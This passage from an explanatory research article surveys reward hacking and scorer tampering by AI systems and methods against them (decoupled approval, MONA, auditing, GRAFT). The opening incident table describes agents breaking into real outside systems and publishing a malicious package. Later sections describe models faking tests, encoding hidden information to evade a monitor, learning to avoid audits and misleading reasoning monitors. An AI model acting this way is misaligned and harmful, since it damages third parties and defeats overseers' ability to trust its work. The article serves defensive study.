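| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually realised that the target was real, and stopped |
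| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its view, and it now describes the models as reckless and biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let them carry on. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from its run one at a time, they judged that 79 percent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

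It is harder to say whether these models were pursuing a score. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. But finding the flag was both the task and the way to a high score, so a model pursuing the score would have behaved much like one pursuing the task. The ExploitGym agents provide clearer evidence, since they carried on after finding their flags because they thought the scorer wouldn't accept them.

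Anthropic's experiments suggest that momentum explains some of the behaviour. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The rules and the value of the flag were the same wherever the reminder appeared, so a calculation about the score wouldn't obviously explain the difference.

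Evidence that the harm was real had less effect. With such evidence added at one point in the run, Mythos 5's output stated that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But the model acted outside the sandbox about 45 percent of the time, with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the model was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

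The Mythos 5 run also exposed a weakness in a scorer used as a filter. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A model can therefore mislead a judge unintentionally by writing down its own mistaken conclusions.

### How much of this applies to an oracle?

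All of these models were agents that could use tools and run programs, and some worked for days. An oracle that outputs one number has far fewer ways to reach its scorer, and no shared service where it could leave messages. The motive applies more directly to an oracle, because one that can't answer a question honestly also has little to lose by tampering.

The tests also encouraged more aggressive behaviour than ordinary use would. They asked the models to attack computers, and developers had removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a separate AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, staff deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure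 in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software setup of its public products.

We also can't estimate how common such attacks are from the incidents companies have disclosed. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only successful break-ins that the search detected, not all attempts to cheat. The search also missed some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across them while preparing material for METR, and only then found the fourth incident.

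## How can a scorer be protected, and at what cost?

Many attacks on scorers relied on access that the designers could have withheld. Wu and Tang's models had permission to overwrite their tests, and the ExploitGym agents had a route to the internet. Designers can remove such access before training starts. They can also change how the AI learns from its score, or pay people to check the results, in case the AI finds an attack that nobody foresaw.

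### Choices in the design

In Wei Dai's version of the counterfactual oracle, the answer stays sealed until the label exists, so it can't influence the label. The profit oracle's designers could also have the scorer fetch the reported profit and copy it to storage that nobody can overwrite before any program parses the forecast. A forecast that exploited a bug in the parser might then falsify the score but not the label, and a second machine with a different parser could detect the discrepancy. This protects the label from the oracle's answer, though not from dishonest managers or another AI. It also has the usual drawbacks of erasure, slow learning and answers that nobody gets to read.

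A scorer that makes a simple comparison has less code for an attack to exploit, and designers can more easily run several independent versions of it, as the Lean community did with proof checkers. But a simple scorer can easily measure the wrong thing, like the one in Moya and colleagues' experiment that checked only the last two digits. Designers give up little by using a simple scorer when the whole answer is a number or a choice from a list, but much more when it is an essay.

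Isolation means keeping the scorer, the solutions and the records on machines that the AI can't reach. This prevents tampering and the theft of answers, but not reward gaming. OpenAI's unsuccessful repairs before the Hugging Face attack show how hard it is to isolate agents that need shared services. An oracle that outputs one number doesn't need these services, so its designers can isolate it much more easily.

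Designers can also restrict the oracle to questions with measurable outcomes, which gives the scorer a real label. This improves validity but rules out many of the questions people most want to ask. Designers can sometimes replace a broad question, such as what causes a disease, with a measurable one, such as which of 40 compounds will slow the growth of diseased cells in a laboratory test. After each erasure, someone would have to test all 40 compounds without knowing which one the oracle chose.

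### Feedback on a different action

Even if an AI can tamper with its feedback, training doesn't have to reward it for doing so. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback is about the action the agent has just taken, so an action that inflates the feedback gets credit for the higher rating. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The supervisor considers long-term consequences, so training needs only one rating per decision.

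For example, suppose an agent works half the time and presses a button the other half. Working deserves a rating of 1. Pressing the button deserves 0, but it adds 10 to the next rating. Ordinary training would credit working with 1 and the button with 10. Under decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks to have rated, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working gets 6 and the button gets 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

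Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the average training update is the same as with honest feedback. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If the button added 10 only to ratings of pressing it, and the agent pressed it half the time, pressing would get an average rating of 5, against 1 for working. If the agent pressed it less than 10 percent of the time, that average would be below 1, and working would still be rated higher. The method may therefore tolerate this kind of tampering if it starts out rare.

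The method was tested in a simulated 3D world called REALab, where the distance between two blocks records the feedback and the agent can push the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples and then open a door to a large one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
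| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, and decoupling then removed two thirds of the remaining tampering. The last 6 percent may be accidental, because the agent with secure feedback moved the blocks just as often and gained nothing by it.

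The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

The method's main burden is the supervisor's work, which the experiment gave to a network. The network had been trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were accurate from the start. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to rate actions that nobody carries out, which is harder than judging results.

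Uesato and colleagues compare their method, decoupled approval, with the counterfactual oracle, which also separates the outputs people see from the ones that earn a reward. Its advantage over the counterfactual oracle is that it wastes no outputs. But it is poorly suited to an oracle that writes text, because the supervisor has to read an answer to rate it. A manipulative answer could raise its own rating, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

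### Learning one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also use approval, this time against reward hacks that take several steps. Their method's full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it:

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + ... + *r*ₜ,

where *t* is the last step. MONA gives it credit only for

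*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The AI can still follow a long plan, but training only teaches it plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

The tampering experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1, and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes an object in front of the camera, it can get two boxes into the hole and earn 2. Even 20 extra moves would subtract only 0.2, so ordinary training favours the hack. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera subtracts 0.01 and earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it.

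The MONA agent didn't learn to block the camera, whereas agents trained to look further ahead did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the original team released for neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9 percent.

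Farquhar and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which its bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but that may not be why the model hid it, because it also did so in a run where the researchers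 accidentally rewarded such mentions.

MONA stopped this, but the hack returned when the researchers based approval on results. They let a fixed model make the loan decision from each summary and used that model's success as the approval, so the summariser learned to pass the nationality on to it. The counterfactual oracle also earns its reward from a measured outcome, but its erased answer can't affect that outcome the way the summary affected the loan decision.

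MONA reduces performance because the AI won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to get AlphaGo's move 37 this way, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that contained the expected outputs. If an oracle's training already rewards each answer separately, MONA adds little. It could help more with agents that work for days, like those in the ExploitGym test, but someone would have to supply approval for thousands of steps.

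A model could supply the approval instead, and Heath tried this with simple classifiers in Camera Dropbox. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so this result doesn't show whether approval from a model is safe.

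### How often would auditors have to check?

Auditors can check a random share of the answers that pass the scorer. This addresses both gaming and tampering, provided that the auditors can recognise them. Suppose an undetected hack scores 1, a detected one scores −*P*, and honest work scores *s* on average. If auditors check a share *r* of the answers and recognise every hack they check, a hack has an expected score of

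(1 − *r*) − *rP* = 1 − *r*(1 + *P*).

Hacking therefore stops paying when

*r* > (1 − *s*)/(1 + *P*).

If auditors recognise only a share *c* of the hacks they check, the required rate is 1/*c* times as high. The table gives the rates for *P* = 1.

| Average score for honest work | Auditors recognise every hack | They recognise 70% | They recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
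| 0.3 | 35% | 50% | 88% |
| Almost 0 | 50% | 71% | Impossible |

Harder tasks need more audits because honest work scores lower on them. In the bottom right corner, even auditing every answer wouldn't be enough. For 10,000 answers to tasks where honest work scores 0.3, perfect auditors would need about 580 hours at ten minutes per audit.

An average detection rate can be misleading, because a capable AI would choose the hack that auditors are least likely to recognise. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of auditors rerunning an AI's work on data the AI hasn't seen. This exposes a trick that works only on the original data, but does nothing to deter one that also works on the new data.

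A larger penalty could reduce the amount of checking needed. With *P* = 9, checking 10 percent of answers would be enough even on the hardest tasks. However, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones when they trained small models against flawed reward models. They held the product of the audit rate and the fine constant. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent increased how often judges preferred the trained model's answers by about 4 percentage points, while rare large fines hardly did better than no audits. Part of the advantage of frequent audits may come from the fact that each audit also replaced the flawed score with a better one.

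Large penalties can also make auditors less careful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the paradox of penalties, a known result from game theory. If auditors decide for themselves whether a check is worth the effort, a larger penalty leads them to check less often, and in equilibrium the AI is no more honest than before. Designers can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance.

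Auditors can also choose which answers to check. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could supply its own test function. At the start, about a quarter of its answers were hacks. A passing answer earned 3.5, a failed one 0.5 and a detected hack −2.5. If we count a failure as 0 and a pass as 1, this corresponds to *P* = 1. The audit budget covered a third of the passing answers.

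When the researchers picked these answers at random, 46 to 56 percent of the model's answers were still hacks late in training. When they instead started with the problems where the fewest answers had passed, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This took about half as many audits, because there were soon fewer passing answers to check. By the formula above, randomly auditing a third of the answers deters hacking only where honest work succeeds more than about a third of the time. That fits the result, although the formula is much simpler than real training.

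The order matters because GRPO gives a passing answer more weight when few other answers to the same problem pass, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with empty answers. Catching a hack on such a problem therefore prevents more harm. The size of the penalty also mattered. When a detected hack scored the same as an ordinary failure, starting with these problems was no better than choosing problems at random.

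Wang and colleagues had less success with targeted audits. They checked answers that one reward model scored much higher than another, but each audit was no more effective than a random one. Targeting also gives the model a threshold to learn, which random audits do not. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits.

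Li and colleagues used an automatic auditor that they assumed was reliable, and Moya and colleagues had the correct solutions for their selective audits. Human audits are slower and less certain. NIST warns that reading every transcript can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 1 percent of transcripts contain cheating, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of those transcripts.

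Auditing is a further problem for the counterfactual oracle, because erasure is meant to keep people from reading an answer, and an auditor who reads it defeats that purpose. Auditors could still check the label against the published accounts, or recalculate the score on another machine, without looking at the forecast. These checks would reveal some tampering but would not detect a manipulative answer.

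### Removing what the model learned from hacks

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to use hacks that it doesn't detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, therefore leave the reward alone and use the monitor to decide where in the model learning takes place. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to a trained model and then works as follows:

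1. The model answers with both sets switched on and receives the usual reward, even for hacks.
2. If the monitor flags an answer as a hack, training changes only the "forget" set. Otherwise, it changes both sets.
3. Alongside this, the model practises with only the "retain" set switched on, usually on tasks that don't allow hacks.
4. After training, the designers delete the forget set.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by making the test always pass, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind.

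With a penalty for detected hacks, the model stopped faking the test but removed the rule in about 26 percent of its answers. The monitor detected none of this hacking. With GRAFT, the model faked the test in up to 38 percent of answers during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they trained both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time, so the monitor's information helped reduce hacking.

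Other methods did less well here. For example, telling the model during training that it may hack reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. GRAFT probably worked partly because faking the test already earned full reward, so the model had little incentive to find the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six toy settings. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor did not detect "indeed", and training with a penalty led the model to use that word consistently. Across the six settings, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method they tested.

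In a larger test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models' programming work. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When they told the trained model to hack, it did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30 percent for the untrained model. Without that instruction, most methods led to hacking in fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

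GRAFT often leaves a model worse at its task than a penalty does. If the model only hacks during training, it never practises the real task, and some useful skills may end up in the neurons that the designers delete. Skipping the practice with only the retain set made performance fall almost to zero in two of the toy settings, but made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle. GRAFT can also fail to remove undetected hacks if they have too little in common with the detected ones.

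The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, not judge models. The researchers also chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

GRAFT lets hacks succeed during training, which is a serious drawback for a boxed AI. Faking a test in a puzzle harms nobody, but an attack on the machine that guards the box could do its damage before anyone deletes the neurons behind it. GRAFT is also poorly suited to the counterfactual oracle, which must choose its answer before it knows whether people or the scorer will see it. With GRAFT, most of the scored answers come from the model with both sets of neurons, while people use the model with only one. Designers could use GRAFT in a first phase of training on old questions, but continuing it during use would break the link between the answers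 that earn a reward and the answers people read.
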